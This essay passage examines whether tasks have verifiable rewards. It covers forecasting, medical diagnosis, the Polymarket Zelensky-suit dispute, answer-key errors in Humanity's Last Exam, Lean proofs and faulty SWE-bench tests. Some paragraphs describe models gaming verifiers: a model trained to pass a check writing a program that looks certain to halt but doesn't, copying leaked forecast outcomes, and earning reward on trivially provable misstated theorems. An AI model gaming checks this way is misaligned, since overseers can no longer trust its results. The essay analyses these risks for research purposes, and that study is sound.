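Later benchmarks have added more checkable instructions, but this limit remains. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) describes two of them. IFBench has 58 types of constraint, each with its own checking function. FollowBench includes requirements about style and content, which a judge model assesses.

### Verdicts that depend on the world

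Some criteria are clear but depend on more than the text. For the task "Forecast whether it will rain in Lisbon on 1 March 2027," the answer "yes" has one correct verdict, whoever judges it. But no program can compute that verdict from the prompt and the answer alone, because it depends on whether it rains that day.

If w stands for what happens in the world, the correct verdict is v(x, y, w). Once the day has passed, a program can compute it by comparing the answer with a rain gauge reading. Kim assumes that correctness depends only on the problem and the solution, which is reasonable for mathematics. A powerful enough computer could derive a mathematical answer key from the problem, so the key only saves work, whereas the rain gauge reading adds new information.

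Before the event, adding more verifiers doesn't help if they all rely on the same evidence. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that no series of such verifiers can be more reliable than the best decision based on that evidence. If the best possible reading of the February weather data gives a 70% chance of rain, accepting "yes" will be right 70% of the time, however many models make the decision.

Waiting for the result works well for weather forecasts because they don't affect the weather. If a model samples eight forecasts, one reading from the gauge is enough to score all of them. It works less well for "Write an email that persuades this customer to renew their subscription." The company can send the customer only one of the eight emails, so it never learns what the other seven would have achieved. It could test different kinds of email on thousands of customers, but that would measure each kind's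 average success, not whether a particular email would have persuaded a particular person. The same problem affects Expert B's standard for replies to psychiatric patients, which was whether the person would go on to seek help.

### Is checking easier than producing?

Wei observed that some solutions are far easier to check than to find, and people often treat this as a general rule. In complexity theory, NP is roughly the class of problems whose solutions a program can check quickly, and P is the class that a program can solve quickly. One problem in NP is to find a Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. A program can easily check a proposed route, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every large network, and if P ≠ NP, no such method exists.

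In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to score real Hamiltonian cycles higher than false ones. It did so 99.3% of the time on new graphs, but couldn't generate a single correct cycle.

When checking an answer is easier than producing one, a verifier can make an unreliable model much more useful. If each output is independently correct with probability p, the chance that at least one of k outputs is correct is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model that succeeds 2% of the time has an 87% chance of producing at least one correct output in 100 attempts, and a verifier can pick it out. Taking the most common answer probably wouldn't work, because about 98 of the attempts would be wrong. But a verifier can't help a model that never succeeds, such as the one that couldn't generate a Hamiltonian cycle.

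The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that such examples prove little, because NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. He offers the halting problem as a counterexample. It is easy to write a program that stops, but no program can verify, for every program, whether that program stops.

A natural reply is that Wentworth compares two unequal jobs. The writer needs only one program that stops and can choose an easy one, while the verifier has to be right about every program. If the verifier can reject any program that doesn't obviously stop, its job becomes easy too. It will reject some good programs, but the writer can always submit a simpler one.

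The writer can also make an output easier to verify by supplying evidence. Multiplying two 300-digit primes is easy, but no known method can quickly tell from the result alone that it is the product of exactly two primes. If the writer also submits the two primes, a program can check the claim in moments. So how hard an output is to verify depends partly on what the task requires the writer to submit.

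More generally, checking an answer is never harder than solving the problem when the solver and the checker face the same question, such as whether a particular network has a Hamiltonian cycle. A method that always finds a cycle when one exists, and reports failure when none does, can also be used to check somebody else's answer. Wentworth's example doesn't contradict this, because being able to write one program that stops gives no method for deciding whether other programs do.

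I think these replies succeed against the example, but they are less reassuring if the program's writer is trying to mislead the verifier. An honest programmer asked for a simple program has no reason to hide a fault in it, but a model trained to pass the check might write one that seems certain to stop and doesn't. Rejecting unclear programs wouldn't catch it, because it would look clear.

The disagreement matters for plans to have AI systems do safety research. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth suggests that the main difference between him and Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, is that Christiano thinks solutions are generally easy to verify. If Christiano is right, people can give difficult research to AI systems and check the results.

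A second model can make checking easier. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike gives the example of a large codebase written by an AI. People are bad at finding subtle bugs, but if another model points to a possible bug, they can much more easily confirm whether it is real.

That works for each bug the second model reports, but it doesn't show that the model has reported them all. A reviewer who has fixed every reported bug still needs a proof of correctness or a good reason to trust the second model.

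## Can a task pass one test and fail another?

A task can pass or fail each of the tests of single ground truth, expert agreement and computability, which makes eight possible combinations of results. Two of them can never occur, because a task that passes the test of computability also has a single correct verdict on each output, whether or not experts agree about it. To pass that test, a program must return the correct verdict on every output. The program's only inputs are the prompt and the output, so its verdict is the same whoever is judging. If a joke were funny to Maria but not to her brother, the program would be wrong for one of them, and the task would fail the test.

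No other result follows from the rest, and each of the six remaining combinations has an example.

| Question | Single ground truth | Expert agreement | Computable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is 12,054 the product of 123 and 98? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does this program ever stop? (Experts see only simple programs.) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Is this hard chess position a win, a draw or a loss with perfect play? | Yes | No | Yes |
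| Would this diet lower a population's death rate over 30 years? | Yes | No | No |
| Is this good story better than a garbled copy of it? | No | Yes | No |
| Which of these two good stories is better? | No | No | No |

Chess is computable because its rules eventually end every game. A program can label each finished position as a win, a draw or a loss and then work backwards. A position is a win for the player to move if at least one move leaves the opponent in a lost position, a loss if every move leaves the opponent in a won one, and otherwise a draw. This would take far longer than anyone could wait with a full board, so strong players still argue about hard positions. But it is feasible when only a few pieces are left. Chess writers long believed that two bishops could not generally beat a lone knight, until Ken Thompson's exhaustive computer search in the 1980s showed that they usually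 can, given enough moves.

The halting example works only because the experts see a small part of the task. They will all agree that a program that prints "hello" once will stop, and that one that counts upwards forever won't. A simple checker could handle those programs too, so a task limited to them would belong in the same row as arithmetic. On the full range of programs, experts could still agree by adopting a convention, such as presuming that any program still running after a year never stops, but they would sometimes all be wrong.

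The answer for the garbled story is more debatable, because someone who shares Hume's view would put "Yes" under single ground truth. The "No" rests on the assumption that a reader who enjoys nonsense could prefer the garbled copy without being mistaken. This disagreement matters little for training, because a program that rejects garbled text will match nearly every reader's verdict.

Experts agree in three of the rows and disagree in the other three, and each group contains every possible combination of results on the other two tests. So neither agreement nor disagreement alone can show whether a task has a single correct verdict or whether a program can compute it.

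Expert agreement can also change while the correct answer stays the same. The diet in the table is a more precise version of the bison-and-broccoli example from *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. Experts might disagree about it today and agree after a 30-year trial, though the diet's effects would not have changed.

### Forecasts

Other facts are unavailable for only a day. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains models to predict them. At 20:00 each day, the system collects questions that should have an answer by the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be between 84 and 85°F. A model searches the web and gives a probability for each event. At 20:30 the next day, the system looks up what happened, calculates the rewards and updates the model. Over successive rounds, the three open models trained this way became more accurate and better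 calibrated, meaning that, for example, events they called 70% likely happened closer to 70% of the time.

Before training starts, a language model removes questions that aren't "objectively resolvable" from public evidence, which amounts to applying the test of single ground truth. The system also leaves out any question whose answer it can't find at the scheduled time. The training therefore favours questions with quick, clear answers, and a model could improve at those without improving at slower or vaguer ones.

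In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel, Franklin and colleagues applied RLVR to questions from a prediction market, where people bet on events. Their fairly small model matched or beat the accuracy of OpenAI's o1. *Future-as-Label* (2026) describes this kind of training as extending RLVR to questions whose answers become known only later.

The reward needs some care, because the forecast is a probability but the event either happens or doesn't. Turtel and colleagues used the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast p and the outcome z, where z is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better, so the reward is the score with a minus sign in front. If the event's real probability is q, the average Brier score is

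q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

This is lowest when p = q, so a model does best on average by reporting the real probability. A simpler reward, equal to the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, would encourage exaggeration. The table compares the two when the real chance of rain is 70%.

| Forecast | Average Brier score (lower is better) | Average simple reward (higher is better) |
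|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.70 |

One outcome can't show that 70% was the right forecast, though. If it rains, a forecast of 100% gets a better Brier score than one of 70%, however weak the evidence for rain was. GRPO compares several outputs for the same question, so on a rainy day it pushes the model towards the most confident forecast of rain. To correct this, the model has to train on many similar questions, including some where it didn't rain. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, warns that rewarding a single outcome can lead models to produce reasoning that merely rationalises it.

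"Will it rain tomorrow?" and "How likely is rain, given tonight's evidence?" are different tasks. Tomorrow's weather will answer the first question, but no single observation can establish the right probability for the second. A long record of forecasts can still show that a forecaster is usually too confident.

Developers can avoid the wait by asking about events that have already happened, provided the model can't find out the result. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a model on more than 2,100 past questions and restricted its searches to information published before each question's cutoff date. The model forecast better than the four frontier models they tested in the same setup, including Claude Opus 4.5. If the restriction failed and a search returned the result, the model could earn a high reward by copying the answer, and the score would look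 like excellent forecasting.

### Diagnoses that nobody confirms

Majumdar puts medical diagnosis among the tasks where enough information would settle every case. Doctors can often get that information. If a doctor calls a lump harmless, a biopsy can usually confirm or refute the diagnosis within days. But a patient with a fever may recover before anyone takes a sample, and then nobody will learn which virus caused the fever. Treatment can also hide the cause. When a patient recovers after taking antibiotics, the infection may have been bacterial, or it may have been a virus that cleared up on its own.

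In all these cases the diagnosis was right or wrong, so each case has a single correct verdict. Training is difficult because the cases with a known verdict aren't typical of the rest. Suppose 1,000 patients have a lump, and 100 of the lumps are cancerous. Doctors biopsy the 200 that look most suspicious and find 80 cancers. The other 20 cancers are among the 800 lumps that nobody tested.

If a developer trains a model only on the biopsied lumps, the model loses no reward for calling all 20 missed cancers harmless, so it can learn the doctors' mistakes as well as their skills. Labelling all 800 untested lumps as harmless would be worse, because the model would lose reward whenever it spotted one of the 20. Following the patients for several years would reveal most of the missed cancers. Biopsying a random sample of the harmless-looking lumps would reveal some of them sooner, but it would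 subject many healthy people to the procedure.

Some diagnoses also depend on the cutoff doctors use. A blood pressure of 135 over 85 counts as high under the main American guideline but not under the main European one. Taking the reading again won't settle whether the patient has high blood pressure, because the guidelines use different cutoffs. The task has to specify which guideline applies.

### Did Zelensky wear a suit?

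A betting dispute in 2025 depended on a similar distinction that nobody had defined in advance. On the website Polymarket, people use cryptocurrency to buy shares in the possible answers to a question. Each share in the winning answer pays a fixed amount, and the others become worthless.

Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had worn military-style clothes in public since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. In May 2025 Polymarket opened a market on whether he would wear a suit before July. According to the rules, which the data site Struct reproduces, the answer would be "Yes" if someone photographed or filmed him "wearing a suit" between May 22 and June 30, and otherwise "No". The images had to be authentic, not AI-generated, and published within the same period. The decision would be based on "a consensus of credible reporting". The rules specified a time zone but didn't define a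 suit.

On June 24 Zelensky wore a black jacket, a collared shirt and black trousers, with no tie, to a NATO summit in The Hague. Bettors on the "Yes" side argued that this was a suit by most definitions and that the press had widely called it one. According to DL News' *Polymarket bettors clash over $14m Zelenskyy suit dispute*, one of them pointed out that the rules depended on what the media believed, so the bettors' own opinions were irrelevant. The "No" side replied that the jacket was more stylised than a normal suit jacket. They also had a precedent, since Zelensky had worn a similar outfit in May and it had not counted as a suit in an earlier market.

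Polymarket leaves such disputes to UMA, a cryptocurrency project whose token holders vote on the answer. Those who have committed more tokens get more votes. Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* gives the results of three votes. In the first two, on proposals from June 25 and June 30, about 93% and 94% of the voting power supported "No suit yet". In the last, after the deadline, 93% supported "No" and 5% supported "Yes". The market closed as "No" on July 8.

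Trading in the market had reached about $14 million when DL News reported on the dispute in the days after the summit. It had passed $160 million shortly before the final decision, according to 404 Media's *Polymarket Gamblers Go to War Over Whether Zelenskyy Wore a Suit*. Polymarket Guide puts the final total at $242 million, and Struct at $275 million. These totals count shares each time they change hands, so they are larger than the amount people stood to lose. The figures suggest that most trading took place after everyone could see the photographs, when people could bet only on how the voters would interpret the rules.

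Many bettors thought the decision was plainly wrong. Protos' *Polymarket’s $58M Zelenskyy suit bet will be decided today* reports that the BBC, Reuters, several other outlets and a well-known menswear commentator had called the outfit a suit. According to DL News, critics also worried that large token holders could secretly collude with bettors to rig ambiguous markets. UMA's chief executive, Hart Lambur, replied that he had seen no evidence of this and that token holders had a strong reason to be honest because a corrupt system would make their tokens worthless.

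Polymarket held that credible reporting had not reached a consensus that Zelensky had worn a suit. Polymarket Guide's *The NATO Dispute*, which is sympathetic to the ruling, found that many articles with "suit" in the headline described only a jacket in the text. It counted only two credible outlets that called the whole outfit a suit, but DL News wrote that most outlets covering the outfit had called it one. Relying on the press to settle the question raised new ones, such as which outlets were credible and whether a headline counted. The ruling was defensible because under the rules anything short of a "Yes" became a "No", but it doesn't establish that the outfit wasn't a suit.

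The outfit may have been designed to be ambiguous. CJR's *Following the Threads* (2025) cites the fashion critic Vanessa Friedman, who described it as part of a collection that Zelensky's team had commissioned to combine features of battlefield clothing and a suit. The criterion looked factual because people had in mind cases that nobody would have argued about, such as a T-shirt or the conventional suit that Zelensky wore for a televised address the night before the invasion.

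The 93% vote doesn't show that the question had a clear answer, because the voters weren't independent experts. UMA keeps votes secret until polling ends, but the results of earlier rounds were public, and anyone who votes with the minority pays a penalty. A token holder who thought the outfit was a suit but expected the others to vote as they had before had a financial reason to vote "No".

The dispute also differs from an ordinary mistake. In March 2025 UMA's voters settled another market by deciding that Ukraine had agreed to a mineral deal with the United States. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Oracle Is Not Enough* that no such deal existed at the time, so anyone could check that the voters were wrong. They propose a system that would fine voters for incorrect decisions, but they exclude markets like the one about the suit, because there is no correct answer to judge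 voters against when the evidence doesn't identify a unique outcome.

Disputes are rare on Polymarket. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) estimates that people challenge only about 1.5% of the outcomes proposed through UMA. Liu and colleagues examined 3,323 challenged cases and found that 54% ended with the verdict "Too early", meaning someone had proposed an answer before the rules allowed one. These cases may not all be simple problems of timing, since they probably include the first two votes on the suit, where "No suit yet" was the market's version of "Too early".

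A task can also have both a vague word and a late answer. In June 2026 a $345 million market on peace between the United States and Iran stalled after the two countries announced an interim agreement. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) explains that the market's rules required a "permanent" end to hostilities. Traders could disagree about what "permanent" meant, and even with an agreed definition, nobody could know on the day of an announcement whether the peace would last.

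Such problems are hard to spot from the wording alone. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, gave four language models the rules of 1,098 markets, half of which had led to a dispute, and asked whether each market was one of the disputed ones. The best model was right 57% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Better models might do better, but some of the information isn't in the rules. The word "suit" caused trouble because of what Zelensky wore a month after the market opened. Once a dispute had begun and the models could search the web, the best one matched about 90% of UMA's final decisions. This shows that it could predict the voters' decisions, which is useful, but on a question like the suit it can't show that the decisions were correct.

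### An order for applying the tests

The order of the tests matters, because some results make others unnecessary and because missing facts or vague words can look like differences of taste. For a new task, it makes sense to break the criterion into separate requirements and take each one through these steps:

1. **Look for a program that computes the requirement itself.** Try to find an output that it accepts and the person who set the task would reject, or the reverse. If a thorough search finds none, use the check. There is no need to ask whether experts agree, because a program that is always correct guarantees a single correct verdict.
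2. **If there is no such program, ask what fact would settle the verdict.** If there is one, gather more information by waiting for the outcome, running a test or using old cases with known results. Then return to step 1, because a program may be able to compute the verdict from the new information.
3. **Give several competent judges the same outputs and facts.** If they agree, their verdicts can serve as training labels, subject to audits in case they share a mistake. If they disagree because they draw the boundary of a word in different places, tighten the wording and start again.
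4. **If they still disagree, treat the verdict as a preference.** Record whose preference it is, and don't describe a high score as proof that the output is correct. This conclusion is provisional, since careful judges can disagree about a fact that nobody has yet discovered.

In step 3, the judges must assess the same outputs. Asking each of them to write an answer and comparing the results can make a factual question look like a matter of taste. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem for language models in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*. In their example, a model names an over-the-counter headache drug 20 times and is right 18 times, answering acetaminophen 6 times and ibuprofen 12 times. A common method that measures confidence by how well the answers match gives it only 0.3. If all 18 correct answers had named the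 same drug, the method would have given 0.9.

Suppose the new task is "Plan a walk from the railway station to the castle that takes less than two hours, avoids steep streets and is pleasant." A program with a map can check that the route starts at the station and ends at the castle, so this requirement passes at step 1.

Judging whether a route meets the time limit requires knowing the walkers' pace. A 7-kilometre route takes 84 minutes at 5 kilometres an hour and 140 minutes at 3, so two judges who imagine different walkers could give opposite verdicts and both be right. Once the walkers state their usual pace, a program can estimate the time. A claim that they will arrive within two hours is still a forecast, which somebody can check when they reach the castle.

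"Steep" needs a tighter definition, because judges with the same height data might disagree about a street that rises one metre in every 15. If the walkers set a limit of one in 12, a program can accept that street and reject any that exceed the limit. They should choose the limit before they see the routes, or they may be tempted to pick one that lets their favourite through. The limit won't capture exactly what everyone means by "steep", and whether the reworded task keeps enough of the original is a separate question.

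That leaves "pleasant". One judge might prefer a route through a busy street market and another a quiet path by the river, and they might still disagree after walking both. The planner should then ask the walkers which they would enjoy more. But both judges would probably reject a route along the edge of a motorway, so a program could reasonably rule that out before the planner asks.

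## Do mathematics and software pass all three tests?

Mathematics and programming are the standard examples of tasks with a verifiable reward, and they pass all three tests if the criterion is narrow enough. There is one correct verdict on whether an answer equals 12,054, or on whether a program passes a given set of tests within a time limit. Experts accept that verdict, and a computer can produce it. But these criteria leave out other things people want, such as the sound working a teacher looks for or code that a company's programmers can maintain.

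### Problems with a final answer

Suppose the answer key gives 1/2 and a model answers 0.5. The answer is correct, but a program that compares characters will reject it. A program that converts both answers to numbers will accept it, but first has to find the answer in the model's output. If the output ends "so the probability is 0.5, not 0.25 as one might expect", a program that takes the last number will compare 0.25 with the key. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (Giannone, Eyceoz and colleagues, 2026) describes such parsers as fragile and slow even in structured fields.

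Converting to decimals can also make the check too lenient. No finite decimal equals 1/3, so the program needs a tolerance. With a tolerance of one part in 10,000, it accepts 0.33333 for 1/3, but it also accepts 10,001 when the answer is 10,000. The real checker described earlier had this flaw.

Exact algebra avoids the tolerance, but it doesn't always work. In 1968 Daniel Richardson proved that no program can always tell whether two formulas are equal for every x if the formulas can freely combine x, rational numbers, π and ln 2 with sines, exponentials and absolute values. Problem-setters avoid this by restricting the form of the answer. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition that developers often use to test models, accepts only whole numbers from 0 to 999. If the natural answer is 1/2, the problem-setter might therefore ask for m + n, where m/n is the answer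 in lowest terms. The verifier only has to check for 3, though a student who wrongly got 2/1 would also answer 3.

Some developers use a judge model to check answers against the key. Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 difficult questions from more than a hundred subjects. According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and nearly 1,000 contributors, a small OpenAI model, o3-mini, compares each answer with the key, so that a decimal can match an equivalent fraction. The judge avoids a parser's errors but can make its own, which are probably rare when it only has to compare two short answers.

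Matching a model's answer to the key perfectly doesn't help if the key is wrong. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) rechecked the whole benchmark. Among the mathematics questions that didn't pass their first inspection, about 37% had an invalid answer in the key. On these questions, the verifier rejects a correct answer and accepts one that matches the faulty key.

Checking only the answer also means the reasoning isn't rewarded. A model could simplify 16/64 by crossing out the two 6s and get the right answer, 1/4. This false rule also works for 19/95 and 26/65 but fails for most fractions, so training on many fractions would discourage it. Training would take much longer to remove a mistake that seldom affects the final answer.

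HLE's makers knew about this problem. If a model gave the right answer for a bad reason, they encouraged the question's writer to change the question, for example by adding more answer choices. The writers' explanations were less reliable than their answers. Zhai and colleagues judged 66% of the explanations for the same mathematics questions invalid. They note that an error in the explanation alone doesn't affect a model's score, because the usual scoring uses only the question and the answer.

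The reasoning behind an answer is also usually either sound or unsound, and mathematicians can usually agree on which, but a program that compares final answers doesn't check the reasoning.

### Formal proofs

Lean checks the reasoning, but it also lets a writer put the word "sorry" in place of a missing proof or add the desired theorem as a new axiom. A verifier that relies on Lean has to reject both, and a program can easily detect them. With those checks in place, the question of whether the text is a valid proof of the formal statement passes all three tests.

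The formal statement may still not say what its author meant. The twin prime conjecture is that there are infinitely many primes p for which p + 2 is also prime, such as 11 and 29. These are two ways to write it:

- For every n, there is a p greater than n such that p is prime **and** p + 2 is prime.
- For every n, there is a p greater than n such that **if** p is prime, then p + 2 is prime.

The first is correct. The second looks similar but is trivial to prove. We can let p = 2n + 4, which is greater than n and is never prime, because it is even and at least 4. In logic, an "if" statement counts as true when its condition is false, so this p meets the requirement. Lean would rightly accept the proof, even though it shows nothing about twin primes.

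Lean's conventions can cause subtler errors. Its natural numbers start at 0, so 3 − 5 equals 0 when both are natural numbers. Someone who copies a formula from a textbook without noticing this can end up stating a different theorem.

Experts can usually agree on whether a formal statement matches the intended one, but the proof checker can't judge this because it receives only the formal text. A judge model could compare the formal statement with the original English, and a program could search for suspiciously short proofs. These checks would catch some errors but wouldn't guarantee a match.

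The risk is greater in training than in publishing a single theorem. Many people will read the formal statement of a famous result, but nobody can read every statement in a training set of many thousands. Faulty statements with trivial proofs are also among the easiest for a model to earn a reward on.

### Patches that pass the tests

SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in 2024, is a widely used benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. For each one, the model receives the project's code and a description of the problem, and writes a change to the code. Hidden tests check that the change fixes the problem and doesn't break anything else. The programmer who originally fixed the problem usually wrote the tests for the fix.

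Passing the tests is a narrow criterion for judging a patch. The project's maintainers have to decide whether to merge it into the main code, and they will have to maintain whatever they merge.

*Research Update* (2025), by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, compared automated tests with human review on 18 tasks from two large software projects. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the original programmers' tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff then read 15 of its patches and judged that none could be merged as it stood, though four had passed every test. Those four all lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one didn't correctly do what the task asked. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one, compared with 1.3 hours for the original programmers to do a task from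 scratch.

That sample was tiny, and the reviewers didn't maintain the projects. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) describes a larger comparison, in which four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 patches written by five AI models. The patches covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had merged years before. They weren't told which patches people had written.

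The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. METR treated this as the highest rate a model could reasonably reach and divided each model's acceptance rate by it, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get 50%. After this adjustment, the models' merge rates were on average about 24 percentage points below their test scores, compared with 35 points without it. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged, even allowing for the maintainers' inconsistency.

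The adjustment is rough. It assumes that maintainers sometimes reject good patches but never accept bad ones. If they do accept some bad ones, the real gap is larger. But if they recognised some of the human patches, as METR admits is possible, the 68% figure is too high and the real gap is smaller.

The maintainers rejected some working patches for being verbose or ignoring the project's conventions, which the tests were never meant to check. They rejected others for breaking unrelated code or failing to solve the stated problem, so the tests had also missed functional errors, as any finite set of tests can.

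The 68% figure is also relevant to the test of expert agreement. Maintainers had originally merged all of those human patches, but current maintainers would have sent about a third of them back. Some of this disagreement may reflect changed standards or the absence of the automatic checks that maintainers normally rely on. The disagreement seems to be mostly about finishing touches, since the maintainers judged that about 85% of the human patches were at least four-fifths of the way to being mergeable.

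METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing mergeable patches. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human programmer usually revises a patch after a maintainer comments. The newest model in the comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and later models may do better. But the comparison does show that a test score can't be read as a merge rate.

### Correct patches that fail the tests

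Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 benchmark problems that the company's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems.

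| Fault | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| Tests require details that a correct solution doesn't need | 35.5% |
| Tests check for features that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

One problem from pylint, a tool that examines Python code, shows the most common fault. The task is to produce diagrams that take account of Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the original programmer happened to choose, which appears nowhere in the task description. A patch that does the same job fails if its function has a different name.

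A problem from the mathematics library SymPy has the second fault. The original patch fixed three bugs in one function, and its tests covered all three, but the benchmark's description mentions only one. Models often fixed that bug but failed the tests for the other two.

OpenAI chose problems that a strong model kept failing, and unfair tests are one reason for such failures, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But 59.4% of the 138 audited problems is 82, so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems are faulty. Epoch AI, a research group, gave a lower estimate of between 5% and 10%, partly because maintainers had merged the original fix for every problem. That shows the original fixes were good, but not that the tests would accept a different correct fix.

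METR's maintainers found little sign of unfair tests. They reviewed 31 failed patches, covering 27 problems, and found a valid patch among them for only one problem. This is hard to compare with OpenAI's result. METR didn't select problems for their difficulty. Its maintainers were also deciding whether to merge, so they could have rejected a patch that worked but was badly written, while OpenAI's engineers were asking whether the tests would reject code that worked.

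A model can pass an unfair test if it remembers the original solution. In one problem from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly specify. While working on the problem, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added a parameter with that name around version 4.1. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. Rewarding a model for passing such tests would favour remembered solutions over equally good new ones.

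OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. It later withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter had flagged 286 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks, and five engineers reviewed each flagged task. They judged 249 broken, or 34% of the public tasks. A separate review by AI agents and a researcher found 27% broken. OpenAI's overall estimate was about 30%.

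The best models passed 80.3% of these tasks, so at least a tenth of the benchmark must have been both broken and passed. Some broken tasks are easy to pass because their tests check too little. Reviewers can disagree about whether a test covers enough. The engineers chose insufficient coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the review by agents.

### Factual questions with an answer key

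Expert-written factual questions seem simpler to verify than software, since the verifier only compares a short answer with a key. "Humanity's Last Exam" prohibited open-ended questions and subjective interpretations, and states that each question has a known solution that is "unambiguous and easily verifiable".

*About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, used one of its agents and independent experts to check 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions from the exam. Published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation. A paper that contradicts an answer could itself be wrong, so these figures don't give an exact error rate. According to an update to the LessWrong post *About 30% of Humanity's Last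 Exam chemistry/biology answers*, Scale AI later ran its own checks and found an error rate of 18%.

HLE's selection method probably raised its error rate. Its makers accepted a question only if leading models failed to give the official answer. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong official answer, and the models answer 80% of the other 950 correctly. That leaves 190 sound questions. All 50 faulty ones may remain too, because a model that answers correctly won't match the official answer. The share of questions with a wrong official answer would then rise from 5% to 21%.

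The human reviewers who could have removed the faulty questions afterwards spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to fully check its accuracy, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

Zhai and colleagues at Alibaba attempted a more thorough revision of all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question, answer and explanation separately, several models tried to solve each question, and a second group of experts made the final decision. They sorted the questions into three groups.

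| Result | Questions |
|---|---|
| Sound as written | 668 |
| Repaired | 1,143 |
| Still uncertain | 689 |

Some of the 1,143 repairs changed only the explanation, so they don't all represent wrong answers. Where the revision changed the question or the answer, models' scores rose by about 30 to 40 percentage points. GPT-5.2, for example, went from 14% to 52%. Many good answers were evidently marked wrong under the old key. The size of the rise may be slightly misleading, though, because models helped to identify faulty questions and propose repairs, which may have moved some answers towards those that models tend to give.

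One correction by Zhai and colleagues shows that it can be hard to tell a wrong answer from an unclear question. The question was about speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. It asked how often the second model would accept if both were the same model. The original answer was less than 100%, because rounding on real hardware makes the two sets of calculations differ slightly. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 100%, as the theory predicts. The original answer is also defensible, since Thinking Machines found that such rounding can change a model's output. The question needed to specify whether it was about the algorithm or the hardware.

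Experts still disagreed on some of the 689 uncertain questions, and others needed unusual assumptions or specialist knowledge the reviewers lacked. Many of these questions may have a single correct answer, but until someone establishes it, a match with the answer key is weak evidence that a model is right.

### A sanity condition for verifiers

A simple check can expose some bad verifiers before training begins. It is the condition from *UI-Mate* mentioned earlier, that the verifier R must satisfy

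R(starting state) = 0 and R(reference state) = 1

where the reference state is an example of the finished task. A verifier that fails the first part would reward a model for doing nothing, and one that fails the second would reject a solution known to be good.

Suppose the task is "Sort the rows of expenses.xlsx by date, oldest first." Verifier A checks only that the oldest expense is in the first row. Verifier B checks that the file is identical to a reference file.

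| State of the file | Correct verdict | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, unsorted | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Reference solution | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Oldest expense first, other rows jumbled | Reject | **Accept** | Reject |
| Sorted, but with two expenses from the same day in the other order | Accept | Accept | **Reject** |

Both verifiers are faulty even though they meet the sanity condition. The condition tests only two states, and the person or model that wrote the verifier may have overlooked the same thing when producing the reference solution. *UI-Mate* therefore adds the two kinds of test in the last rows. The verifier should reject a "hard-negative probe", which is a plausible but incorrect result, and accept an "alternative-positive probe", which is a correct result that differs from the reference. Bercovich compares two experts' verifiers to look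 for the same faults.

SWE-bench's tests meet the sanity condition by design, because some of them fail on the original code and all of them pass with the original programmer's patch. The faulty pylint and SymPy problems met it too. A wrong answer key also meets it, since the verifier rejects a blank answer and accepts the official one. An alternative-positive probe that gave the function another name would have exposed the pylint problem.

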